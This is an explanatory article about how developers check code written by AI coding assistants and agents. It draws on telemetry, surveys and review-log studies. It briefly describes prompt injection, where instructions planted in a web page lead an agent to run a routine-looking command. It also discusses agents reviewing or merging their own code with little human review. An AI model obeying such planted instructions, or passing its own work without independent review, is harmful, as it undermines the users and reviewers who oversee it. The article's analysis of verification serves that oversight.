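# How developers check AI-written code, and how much faster AI coding assistants make them

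## What is a developer supposed to check when an AI writes the code?

AI coding assistants are programs that turn half-typed code or a request in plain English into new code. They run on large language models, which are trained on huge collections of text and code to continue a given text. These models make mistakes, so the developer has to check whether the code does what it should. Verification is anything the developer does to find out, such as reading, running or testing the code, or asking a colleague to look at it. Developers decide many times a day how much to verify, and their decisions affect how safe the software is and how much time the assistant saves them.

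### The kinds of coding assistant

Autocomplete is the simplest kind of AI coding assistant. While the developer types, the tool shows a proposed continuation in grey, from a few characters to a whole function, and one keystroke accepts it. With a chat assistant, the developer describes a problem, often pastes in some code, and copies the suggested code into the right file. A coding agent edits files and runs commands by itself over many steps. It can search a program for a fault, change several files, run the tests, and try again if they fail.

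Some agents, such as Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic, work on the developer's own computer. Others work in the background, such as Copilot on GitHub, a website where developers store and share code. Copilot opens a pull request, pushes its changes and requests a review when it has finished, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025). A pull request is a proposed change to a shared code base, which a colleague usually reviews before anyone merges it.

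Many products combine all of these, and the categories overlap. For verification, they differ mainly in how much a person has to check at once. An autocomplete user checks a line or two that they were about to write anyway, while an agent's user may have to check a finished change across a dozen files, plus the commands the agent runs along the way.

### One bug fix, from request to release

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and a customer complains about being charged for delivery on an order of exactly £50. The bug is in one line of code, which tests whether the total is greater than 50 instead of at least 50. Adding one character fixes it. Even a change this small can go through five checks before customers see it.

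The first check may come when the developer decides whether to accept a suggestion. With autocomplete, they start to retype the condition and the tool offers the rest. They can catch a wrong variable name or a reversed comparison by comparing the suggestion with what they had in mind. They won't learn this way that the shop's mobile app has its own copy of the delivery rule, because nothing on the screen mentions the app. With an agent, the developer may not make this check at all. According to Anthropic's *How we approach security*, Claude Code asks before it edits a file in Manual mode, but in Accept Edits mode it can edit files in the working folder without asking.

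The developer next reads the changed lines in a "diff", which marks what was removed and what was added. A careful reader will notice changes that nobody requested, such as an agent also altering how the shop rounds its prices. In its guide for code reviewers, Google tells them to look at every line in general and to understand what all of the code does, but lets them sometimes scan data files and "generated code". That term probably means the output of conventional tools, since the guide contrasts such material with anything written by a human. Code from a language model fits neither description well. Each line can contain the sort of misjudgement a human might make, so the permission to scan is a poor guide to reviewing it. Even a full reading of the diff won't reveal the forgotten copy of the rule in the mobile app, because a diff shows the lines that changed.

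Running tests does part of this checking. A test is a small program that runs part of the software and compares the result with the expected one. Tests can reveal damage in distant parts of a program that no reader of the diff would think to inspect, but they only cover the cases someone wrote down. If the shop's tests passed while the bug was live, none of them tried an order of exactly £50. The developer can ask the assistant to add that test. But if the £50 is meant to be the total after discounts and the assistant assumed it was the total before them, the new code and the new test will contain the same error, and the test will pass.

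A developer who uses an agent may also have to approve its commands. To fix the bug, an agent has to search files, run the tests and perhaps install a missing component. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code as read-only by default. In Manual mode, it runs a built-in set of harmless commands without asking, such as listing the files in a folder. Before any command that could modify the system, it shows an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow the action. The user can allow it once or from then on, and the second choice saves an allow-rule, which approves a class of commands in advance. Anthropic lists such rules as a remedy for "prompt fatigue", so it evidently expects people to tire of the prompts. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model judges the actions instead of the user, and some developers turn the prompts off altogether.

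An approval prompt can prevent harm that later checks could only discover. Faulty code doesn't affect customers until somebody releases it, but a command that deletes a folder or sends out a password takes effect at once. However, the user sees the text of the command, which may reveal little about its consequences. A command to run the tests looks routine, yet it executes whatever the test files contain, including lines the agent has just written. The text also doesn't show where the idea for the command came from. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants malicious instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, and the resulting command may look routine. Anthropic describes several safeguards against this, concedes that no system is immune to all attacks, and makes the user "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval".

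The last check before the merge is the review of the pull request. Google describes its own thorough version of this review. The author uploads the change with a description, reviewers comment on the diff, the author revises it, and a reviewer marks it "looks good to me". The change needs three approvals: one from another engineer, who checks that the code is correct and comprehensible; one from an owner of that part of the code base; and one from someone qualified in the style of the programming language. One person often gives all three. When several people share the review, the owner can focus on whether the change belongs in that part of the code base and leave the details of each line to the engineer who reviewed it first, so a change with several approvals may have been read closely only once.

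A colleague may well know about the mobile app's copy of the rule, so review is the most likely of these checks to catch the problem. But Google ranks correctness below comprehensibility among the benefits of review, and calls review "neither a panacea nor the only check". Reviewers also look at the finished code, so if an agent ran a harmful command while writing it, the diff may not show that command.

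Agents also complicate review, which is meant to be done by someone other than the author. A developer who uses autocomplete or chat is still the author, but when an agent writes the whole change, the developer who requested it may be the first human to read it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that in a repository (a project's store of code) that requires approvals, the requester's own approval of Copilot's work does not count, so another reviewer must approve it. In repositories without that requirement, which may include one-person projects, the developer decides whether anyone else reviews the change. In both cases, GitHub's advice on responsible use is always to review and test what the agent produces before merging it, and it warns that syntactically correct code may still be insecure.

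After the merge, the shop releases the new version, and from then on its customers are the most likely to find any remaining fault.

### The process as imagined and as done

Together, these instructions rely on a person who reads every line and judges every prompt. Safety researchers would call this work-as-imagined, meaning people's stated or unstated assumptions about how a job should be done. Work-as-done is how people actually do it, on one occasion or as a routine. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can we ever imagine how work is done?*, traces the distinction to French ergonomics of the 1950s and argues that a gap between the two is unavoidable, because whoever prescribes work must also imagine the conditions in which it will be done, and those conditions vary in all but a few very regular industries. The instruction to read every line is realistic only if the change is small enough to read, the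 reviewer knows that part of the program, and there is enough time. If an agent returns two thousand changed lines on the afternoon of a deadline, the instruction still applies, but the change is too large to read in the time left.

Hollnagel does not regard the gap between imagined and actual work as an error in itself. He would find out what determines how people work and keep the variation within acceptable limits, rather than force them to follow the imagined version or rewrite the rules to match whatever they do. Hollnagel and Clay-Williams likewise present the two concepts as a way to compare expected and actual work without insisting that one is right. This is a sensible approach to checking code. A developer who skims three hundred lines of sample data and studies the ten lines that take payments has broken the rule but used their attention well. The two concepts don't establish which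 limits are acceptable, so developers also need some notion of danger.

Hollnagel also distinguishes the assumptions people make about their own work from those they make about the work of others. A person who plans their own day soon notices when it goes differently and adjusts. People who write procedures for others to follow at another time and place get little such feedback, and the vendors' instructions above are procedures of this kind. By this reasoning, it is plausible that developers have a fairly accurate picture of their own habits. It is less obvious that they can judge their own speed, because a developer who finishes a task with an assistant never sees how long it would have taken without one.

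### Why people monitor reliable machines poorly

Older research on automation gives reason to doubt that people skip only the checks that don't matter. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants and flight decks where designers had automated most of the control and left a human operator to watch the machinery and step in when it failed. She argues that this gives people the task they are worst at. Studies of vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken, and operators do not monitor equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what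 they are.

Bainbridge described a problem that even an attentive monitor could not solve. A plant installs a computer because it makes some decisions faster than a person and uses more information, so a person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the plant chose the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the job, that judgement is a questionable standard for checking the computer. Bainbridge concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". Operators also lose skill, because automation takes away the regular practice that gives them the knowledge they need in an emergency. She cited an experiment by Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

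Not all of this applies to programming. A chemical process keeps running while the operator thinks, but a developer can leave a diff until the next day and test the code as often as they like before release. A developer who keeps seeing faulty suggestions also isn't monitoring a source where little happens. The argument fits best where an assistant makes few errors, and where prompts arrive in the middle of an agent's run. More generally, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review built on case studies, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. It also reported a new one from cloud computing, where cheap resources can lead to less dependable systems when developers bypass company procedures.

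Checking an automated system less because it is usually right is usually called automation complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the empirical studies and found that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. In the vigilance studies, by contrast, subjects had too little to look at. A developer can be in either situation, watching an agent's progress or answering messages while it works. "Complacency" is therefore a slightly unfair word, since a person who shifts their attention to the task that seems to need it more is not necessarily being careless.

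### Hazards, and the two meanings of "faster"

Whether a skipped check is dangerous depends on the conditions around it. In safety engineering, a loss is harm to anything that the people concerned value, such as life, property or confidential data. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a state of a system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions. A toxic cloud released from a chemical plant is therefore a hazard even if the wind carries it away from people and nobody is hurt. The handbook also distinguishes hazards from their causes, such as a distracted operator.

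By that standard, a developer who did not read a line of the code is a possible cause. The hazard would be that a shop runs unverified code with access to its customers' card details, and the loss would be the theft of those details. A year without a theft does not show that the hazard was absent, because no attacker may have tried to steal them.

The *STPA Handbook* traces many unsafe decisions to a controller's mistaken picture of the system. Beliefs about speed can be mistaken in the same way. If a manager thinks an assistant halves the time for a bug fix and sets deadlines to match, the schedule loses the hours for reading and review, whether or not the belief is true. The perceived speed-up, which is the time developers say AI saves them, therefore needs to be distinguished from the measured speed-up, which is the saving found by comparing task times or output with and without AI. METR,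 an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recorded both for the same developers in a 2025 randomized trial.

The measured figure depends on when timing stops. If the shop's developer had timed the bug fix only until the corrected line appeared, the measurement would have missed nearly all of the verification, and the developer's own hours would not have included the colleague's review.

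## What do acceptance rates reveal about checking?

The companies that sell coding assistants cannot see whether a developer has read a suggestion. However, their tools record what the developer did with it. A common summary of this telemetry, meaning usage data that a tool records automatically, is the acceptance rate:

acceptance rate = suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown, in a stated period

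*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) describes the log that GitHub's Copilot kept when it was still an autocomplete tool. Copilot recorded when it showed a suggestion and when the developer accepted it. It then compared the accepted text with the file after 30 seconds and after two, five and ten minutes. Copilot counted the text as unchanged if all of it was still there exactly as accepted, and as mostly unchanged if edits amounted to less than a third of it. A suggestion that the developer had deleted counted as neither.

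Suppose a developer sees 100 suggestions and accepts 30, then later deletes 10 of the 30 and rewrites another 10. The acceptance rate is 30%, but only 10 suggestions survive unchanged, which is 10% of those shown and a third of those accepted. A claim about "surviving code" can use either denominator, so readers need to know which one it uses to interpret it.

None of these figures shows whether the developer read the code. The developer may have studied the 10 untouched suggestions and found them correct, or never looked at them again. The 10 deletions may have followed careful reading, a failed test or a change of plan.

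### What the early Copilot studies found

Ziegler and colleagues, who worked at GitHub, studied which usage measure best matched developers' own sense of their productivity. They emailed a survey to 17,420 users of Copilot's free preview and linked 2,047 replies to four weeks of telemetry. The survey asked how much people agreed with twelve statements, including that they completed tasks faster with Copilot.

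These users accepted 27% of the suggestions they saw. Within ten minutes of accepting suggestions, the average user had deleted or heavily rewritten 24% of them, made smaller changes to 30%, and left 46% unchanged.

The acceptance rate had the strongest correlation of any measure with the average survey score, at 0.24. The share of accepted suggestions that survived had almost no correlation with that score, at 0.07 or less for every interval. Ziegler and colleagues explain that a suggestion can be useful as a template even if the developer then changes it. That is plausible, but a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores between people. The correlation may also arise because people who already trust the tool both accept more suggestions and report greater productivity. The study did not measure how well anyone checked the code, and Ziegler and colleagues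 point out that perceived productivity may differ from actual productivity.

The paper also describes ways the rate could rise without any benefit. A developer with a faulty tab key might accept 80% of suggestions by accident. A vendor could cut each suggestion in half and show the halves one after the other, which would turn one acceptance into two without adding many rejections. Comparisons between tools are also unreliable. The paper cites a rate of 10% for an earlier Microsoft tool and attributes the difference to the kind of suggestion or the design of the interface. Developers in METR's 2025 trial accepted under 44% of what their newer tools generated.

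Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied what programmers do between the log entries. They gave 21 people in their own organisation a coding task of about 20 minutes with Copilot. Straight afterwards, each participant watched a recording of their session, divided at every log entry, and labelled each segment with one of twelve activities. Participants accepted 34% of the 1,024 suggestions Copilot showed, and individual rates ranged from 14% to 61%.

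Verifying suggestions took up 22% of the average session, more than any other activity, and some of it came after acceptance. In 61 stretches, participants reported accepting a suggestion they had not fully verified, intending to do so later. Copilot showed its suggestions in plain grey, and some participants accepted them to see the code in the editor's usual colours before judging it. Others let Copilot finish several lines so that they could assess them together. Participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before fully verifying them, compared with 18% of those they had verified first.

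This habit distorts any estimate of checking that counts only the time before acceptance. For the deferred suggestions, participants spent an average of 3.3 seconds before accepting, but 15.2 seconds when the researchers included the checking afterwards. Participants began verifying immediately after accepting in only 53% of these cases. In the others, they may have checked later or not at all. The labels don't show which, because the ready-made label for unverified acceptance included a plan to verify. A participant with no such plan would have had to write their own label and admit to the researchers studying them that they didn't intend to check.

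Rejections are just as hard to interpret. A developer rejects a suggestion by pressing the escape key or typing something else. While participants were writing instructions for Copilot, it interrupted them with 234 suggestions, and they accepted 11%. Mozannar and colleagues conclude that programmers ignore suggestions at such moments. Rejected suggestions can therefore include many that nobody considered, so a low acceptance rate isn't a sign of strict checking.

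### Why survival is not a better test

Mozannar and colleagues argue that accepting suggestions first and checking them later inflates acceptance rates. They recommend counting suggestions still in the code after a period such as ten minutes. This count excludes suggestions that developers accept and then delete within that period, but it introduces a different problem.

Suppose three developers see the same 100 suggestions, of which 30 look plausible. Ten of the 30 are correct as written, ten need rewriting and ten are useless.

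| How the developer works | Accepted | Later deleted | Later rewritten | Acceptance rate | Unchanged, as a share of those shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads after accepting | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30% | 10% |
| Reads before accepting | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20% | 10% |
| Never reads | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30% | 30% |

The developer who never reads the suggestions has the best survival figure and an acceptance rate as high as anyone's. The 20 faulty suggestions will probably cause trouble, but long after the ten minutes are over.

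Few people are that careless, and developers can check code without reading it. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) reviews a style of work in which the developer describes what they want and checks the result by running it instead of reading the code. These developers would throw out code that visibly fails, so their deletions would look much like those of someone who reads the code. But they would keep code that appears to work and stores passwords unsafely.

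### How agents change the measure

A developer using a coding agent can accept a whole set of edits at once, and the log may look the same whether they read every changed file or only the first. If the agent can edit files without asking, there may be no decision to log. The agent may also rewrite its own code after a failed test, so code can disappear without anyone having judged it. The rate at which users approve an agent's commands also doesn't show whether they understood the commands.

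The sets of edits are also getting larger. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, publishes an index showing that the number of AI edits per developer has nearly tripled since the first week of January. The median size of a pull request has more than doubled over the same period, so one decision to merge now typically covers much more code.

Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago used Cursor's data for the most detailed study of who accepts agents' code. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter summary by Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, gives the sample as 86,665 developers in 1,000 organisations. Developers with more work experience accepted the agent's code more often. For each additional 6.6 years (one standard deviation), the acceptance rate was about 6% higher relative to the average. If the average were 50%,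 that would mean 53%. The difference remained after Sarkar controlled for role, seniority and sector.

With autocomplete, by contrast, junior developers accepted more. Mozannar and colleagues had also found a lower acceptance rate among their more experienced programmers (30%) than among the others (38%), but considered 21 people too few to draw a conclusion. Schulz (2025), writing for Cursor in *The productivity impact of coding agents*, says the company had expected less experienced developers to accept more from agents too. He suggests that experienced developers may use agents more skilfully, choose tasks with clearer limits, or be more willing to accept code because they are confident that they can evaluate it.

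Cursor's data for June 2026 cover agents that run on remote computers. As conversations with these agents get longer, the share of their pull requests that developers merge falls from 67% to 59%. That rate leaves out conversations that produced no pull request, which are much more common among short ones. Only about a third of one-message conversations lead to a pull request, compared with more than four in five of those with twelve or more messages. As a result, roughly 22 of every 100 one-message conversations end in a merge, compared with at least 47 of every 100 in the longest group, so the chance of usable work more than doubles.

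A merge is weak evidence that anyone checked the code. *Coding Agents*, Amplifying's analysis of GitHub activity, puts the merge rate for Claude Code's pull requests at 91.5%. In the more significant repositories, someone other than the author had reviewed only 33.3% of Claude Code's pull requests. The two figures may cover different sets of projects, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The review figure also leaves out reading by the author, so Amplifying goes a little too far in concluding that a high merge rate with a low review rate means the agent merges its own work. A developer who opened the pull request in their own name may have read every line before merging it.

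Some changes no longer have an acceptance step. *Interesting AI coding stats from Cursor*, an article in Gergely's software engineering newsletter, reports that agents' commits (saved sets of changes) without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. The heading applies the figure to changes, but the explanation applies it to developers. The difference matters because the most active tenth of Cursor's users account for nearly two-thirds of its token use, a measure of how much text the models process. A small group could therefore produce a large share of the commits made without a manual step, while most developers kept that step. Some developers who skip it may still read the code later, in the pull request.

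### Better code or weaker checking?

According to Schulz, whether a user accepts an agent's edits depends on how well the edits match what the user wanted and on the user's threshold for applying generated code. A high acceptance rate can therefore mean the code is good or the threshold is low.

Several findings favour the first explanation. In Sarkar's data, experienced developers were more likely to ask for a plan before any code, and people who planned first liked more of the agent's code. Anthropic found that Claude Code succeeds more often for users who know the subject of the task well, though the gap between experts and people of intermediate knowledge was modest. Experienced developers also accept less from autocomplete, whereas they should accept more if they simply checked less. This last finding is weaker evidence, because a line of autocomplete takes seconds to read and an agent's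 edits may take an hour, so an experienced developer might be strict about the first and lenient about the second.

Sarkar also measured how often developers reverted, or undid, changes after merging them. When Cursor made its agent the default, merges rose by 39% in 24 organisations that already used the product, relative to eight that did not. The share of changes that were later reverted did not change significantly over the following six months. A sharp drop in checking might have produced more reverts. But the comparison covers only 32 organisations, and developers can fix a fault with a new change instead of a revert. Schulz adds that the rate of bug fixes fell slightly, which could mean that there were fewer bugs or that people found fewer of them.

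Better code alone does not easily explain some other findings. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership notes that designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did. Designers are unlikely to write better technical instructions than engineers, but they may ask for simpler things or judge the result by how the page looks. Heavy users also have less attention to give to each change. In Cursor's most engaged group, 86.6% had started a conversation while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users in the band just above the median. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when several tasks compete for a person's attention.

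As models improve, the acceptance rate becomes less useful for telling these explanations apart. Suppose an agent makes 100 sets of edits and 70 are correct. A developer who catches every fault accepts 70%, and one who never looks accepts 100%. If a better model gets 95 right, the careful developer accepts 95%, only five points less than the one who never looks. A manager who sees a team's rate climb from 70% to 95% can't tell whether the team has a better model and checks as carefully as before, or has the same model and now accepts 25 of the 30 faulty sets.

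To measure how well developers check AI-written edits, researchers would need to compare how often they accept sound edits with how often they accept faulty ones. A developer who doesn't check accepts both at the same rate, while one who checks well accepts a much smaller share of the faulty ones. Ordinary telemetry can't provide this comparison because the faulty edits haven't been identified when the developer accepts them, so researchers would have to plant the faults themselves.

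## How much generated code do developers and their reviewers read?

Telemetry can't show whether anyone read the code, so several organisations have asked developers directly. In October 2025, Sonar, which sells software for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who used AI at work, most of them software engineers. According to Sonar's press release, 96% don't fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, 48% always check it before committing it, and 38% find it harder to review than their colleagues' code.

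### What developers say about their own checking

The first two figures come from a list of statements, each with five possible answers from "completely agree" to "completely disagree". In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), only 4% completely agreed with "I trust that AI code is functionally correct". The 96% figure covers everyone else, including people who somewhat agreed and developers who think the code is usually right, so it mainly shows that few people consider AI infallible.

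In the survey, 48% of respondents completely agreed with the statement "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it", 27% somewhat agreed, 11% neither agreed nor disagreed, 11% somewhat disagreed and 3% completely disagreed. ITPro left out the word "always" and reported that fewer than half of developers review the code before committing it, which the survey did not find. A developer could honestly answer "somewhat agree" whether they check everything except throwaway scripts or check half the time.

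The statement also doesn't define "check", which might mean reading every line or running the program once. A developer who commits first and then reads the whole diff in the pull request would have to disagree with the statement. On the other hand, developers may overstate how carefully they check.

Sonar asked developers whether reviewing AI-generated code takes "more or less effort than reviewing code written by developers", and 38% said more, while 27% said less. Among developers with up to ten years' experience, 40% said more, compared with 29% of those with at least twenty. The less experienced group was also more likely to agree that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable (66% against 48%). Sonar suggests that experienced developers may choose their uses of AI more carefully or believe they can catch its mistakes. If they are just more confident, their lower figures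 don't show that they miss fewer faults.

Sonar's press release calls the gap between distrust and checking "verification debt", a term that Werner Vogels, chief technology officer of Amazon's cloud computing business, used at the company's annual conference in December 2025. As with a loan, a developer saves time now by leaving code unchecked, but somebody may have to spend more time on it later. The term suits Sonar's business, because the company sells a code checker called SonarQube. The last chapter of its report promotes SonarQube and claims that developers who don't use it are 80% more likely to report that AI led to more frequent outages. That claim compares 7% of non-users with 4% of users, and teams that buy a code checker probably differ from other teams in other ways too.

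Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, also asked about trust, and its result looks like the opposite of Sonar's but is compatible with it. More than 87% of the 14,304 people who answered the question had some level of trust in AI output. The largest group, 48.0%, chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Another 16.3% trusted it for low-risk tasks only, 16.3% for many tasks but not for important decisions, and 6.6% for important decisions too. Most developers thus trust AI only under certain conditions, and one who reads every line could belong to both Stack Overflow's 87% and Sonar's 96%. But the 48% figure doesn't show how often developers verify the output.

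Stack Overflow calls the 87% a huge increase from 31% a year earlier. Some of the increase probably comes from the way the survey measured trust. The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025) described the 2025 result in terms of accuracy, with 46% of developers saying they did not trust the accuracy of AI. Someone who doubts AI's accuracy and checks all its work would have looked distrustful in 2025 but could look trusting in 2026. Our World in Data also points out that respondents choose to take part, so they aren't a random sample of developers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI generate code in areas they already know, where they are better able to judge it.

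Surveys that ask about understanding suggest that many checks are shallow. Inc. Russia reports that in a 2026 survey of 377 engineers and team leads by LeadDev, a publication for software managers, 82% said that people at their company still check most or all AI-generated code by hand. However, 58% understood only the general intent of the code, 11% mainly checked that it ran and passed its tests, and 26% were confident that they understood it as well as code written by a person. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports that 81% of respondents to a survey by TestMu AI, which sells testing tools, admitted to merging AI-generated code that they didn't fully understand. Neither article gives a comparable figure for the years before AI, when developers also merged colleagues' code that they didn't fully understand.

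Developers also say they spend more time checking code. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers for its 2026 report. According to *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, 58% spent more time reviewing AI output and 42% spent more time correcting it. The outsourcing company BairesDev surveyed 705 developers in August 2026, and 67% reported spending more time on checking. But the share who used AI for at least half of their code had risen from 12% to 42% in a year, as Inc. Russia notes. With far more generated code to check, they may have spent more time on it in total but less on each line.

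### What logs show about colleagues' review

GitHub and similar sites record who reviewed a pull request, so researchers don't have to rely on what people say about it. The logs can show whether a second person looked at the code, but they don't record the author's own reading, so researchers can't use them to disprove a developer's claim to check everything.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and counts those that a human other than the author formally reviewed. The share reviewed stayed at about 80% for pull requests with no trace of AI, roughly the same as in early 2024, before agents were in use. It was typically lower for those with traces of AI, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. This gap disappears when the study weights by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a few prolific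 people rather than general leniency towards AI-generated code.

Among the heaviest users of agents, called fleet operators in the study, the review rate fell below 30%. This low rate is partly a selection effect, because these developers already received less review than others before they had agents. Colleagues had reviewed only about half of their pull requests in early 2024. In repositories that were active throughout the period, the rate fell less, to a median of 40%.

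Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on every type of pull request. The study treats this as a sign that they paid less attention. That is plausible, but if AI takes more lines to do the same job, the figure would fall even if reviewers read just as carefully. The comparison between pull requests with and without traces of AI is also imprecise, because code pasted from a chat assistant may leave no trace. Only 17% of pull requests carried traces by the end, so the group without them probably contains plenty of generated code.

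Other studies of AI-assisted pull requests have found mixed results. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests that people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged pull requests from five coding agents faster, on average, than human ones, but pull requests from four of the agents received more comments than human ones.

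The two results are compatible if reviewers treat changes under a person's name as that person's ordinary work and check changes under an agent's name more closely. Neither study tests this explanation. Comment counts can also be misleading if they include automated comments.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

The fullest account of review under pressure comes from one software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. Most companies had AI tools by then (Google's 2025 DORA report on software development put adoption at 90%), but few had set a public target and kept records this complete.

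He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed the company's logs from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines, so the increase did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

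The company's number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the baseline, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%.

Applied to 100 pull requests before the change and the 310 that the company would handle afterwards, these shares give the following approximate numbers:

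| What human reviewers did | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People therefore commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. This fits the study's other finding that there were 50% more reviewers, while the median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month. Meanwhile, the number of pull requests that no colleague reviewed grew about ninefold.

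Some reviewers who approved pull requests without commenting may have read all the code, but the workload makes it unlikely that reviewers read everything as they did before. Counting only pull requests that people reviewed, each reviewer handled about 1.6 times as many, and the median pull request was 1.7 times as long. Reading all of them in full would have meant reading nearly three times as many lines.

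Reviewers don't seem to have checked AI-authored changes less closely than other changes. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those with the AI label were no less likely to get a human review and received about 9% more human comments. Bots wrote about half of all comments, and the comparison excludes these. The decline in review therefore seems to have affected all of the company's code, including code written by hand.

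AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge, including time spent waiting for a reply. For pull requests that received a commented human review, the 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose from about 63 hours to a peak near 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank again because more changes skipped this kind of review.

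Michels and colleagues cite team-level telemetry in which code-review time rose far more, by 441%, to over five times its original level. This doesn't establish that reading time rose fivefold unless the measurement excludes time spent waiting.

### What a flat revert rate can show

Reverts made up a slightly smaller share of all the company's pull requests than before. One might expect that share to rise if reviewers were missing many more faults. The share of pull requests that developers merged also changed little, from 91% to 85%, though a merge is weak evidence of quality.

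Leaving aside reverts for other reasons, such as a change of plan, the revert rate is the product of two quantities:

revert rate = share of changes with a serious fault × share of those that someone notices and reverts

If 40 of 1,000 merged changes have a serious fault and developers notice and revert half of them, the revert rate is 2%. If the number of faulty changes doubles to 80 but developers notice and revert only a quarter, the rate is still 2%. Reading less of the code could plausibly cause both changes, by letting more faults through and leaving fewer people who know the code well enough to spot them later.

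The flat revert rate is evidence against a large increase in changes that break the product at once. Customers or monitoring systems notice such failures whether or not anyone read the code, so a large increase should have produced more reverts. He and colleagues therefore treat their result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they acknowledge that the measure misses defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. It is also weak evidence about slow-acting faults in the newest code, because AI-authored pull requests increased most steeply in the last months of the study.

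He and colleagues also looked for repairs that developers made without a revert. After an AI-authored pull request, the same author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so these authors seem to have been busier in general. The researchers could not link each fix to the lines it repaired, and they counted reverts without tracing each one to the change it undid. They therefore can't establish whether AI-authored changes needed undoing more often than others.

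The number of failures can also grow while the revert rate stays constant. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, a company has 3.1 times as many reverts, and its customers are affected by the total number of failures.

### When there is too much code to read

Some projects now move too fast for anyone to read the code line by line. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, described porting 535,496 lines of it in 11 days, or about 48,700 lines of the original source a day. The average developer at the company studied by He and colleagues changed 12,505 lines in all of April 2026, with AI writing most of the code. Sumner's port covered nearly four times that many lines each day.

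At one second per line, which is too fast to understand most code, a reader would need 13.5 hours for each day's share of the port and nearly four working weeks for all of it. The ported version may be longer or shorter than the original, but a moderate difference in length would not make it readable in 11 days.

Advocates of faster development can reply that nobody needs to read the code, because tests and automated reviewers can check it. This argument is strongest for a port, because the old program already defines the correct behaviour, and developers can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. Tests written for the old version also can't be based on a misunderstanding by whoever wrote the new one. Automated testing also avoids a problem with the human monitors Bainbridge described, who lost concentration after half an hour.

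Developers have also long relied on compilers to translate their programs into processor instructions, which hardly any of them read. But a compiler follows fixed rules that its makers can test on many programs. It also starts from an exact description of what the program must do, whereas a coding agent often starts from a few sentences in English and has to fill in the rest.

A new feature has no old version to compare with, so the tests depend on someone having understood the request. If the agent writes them, they may repeat its mistake, as with the online shop's £50 threshold. Automated review has a similar weakness when the same system writes and reviews the code. In LeadDev's survey, 47% said their company lets agents review code the agents wrote themselves. Inc. Russia warns that a model rereading its own code may miss its errors, particularly security weaknesses and hidden logic errors.

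Static analysis avoids this problem. It searches code for known patterns of error without running it, and gives the same result each time. In Sonar's survey, 57% of respondents said their team used it on AI-generated code. It can find an unused variable or a familiar security mistake, but it cannot determine whether the shop meant £50 before or after discounts.

Many teams that read less of their code don't run automated checks in place of that reading. Only 41% in TestMu AI's survey ran automated checks on AI-written code before merging it, while 55% relied on manual review. Teams that used one AI model to judge another's code were also more likely to ship code they didn't understand (29% against 15%). The AI judge may not be the cause, since teams with more code than they can read have the most reason to use one. TestMu AI's chief executive recommends validation by a system independent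 of the model that wrote the code, which is good advice, though his company sells something similar.

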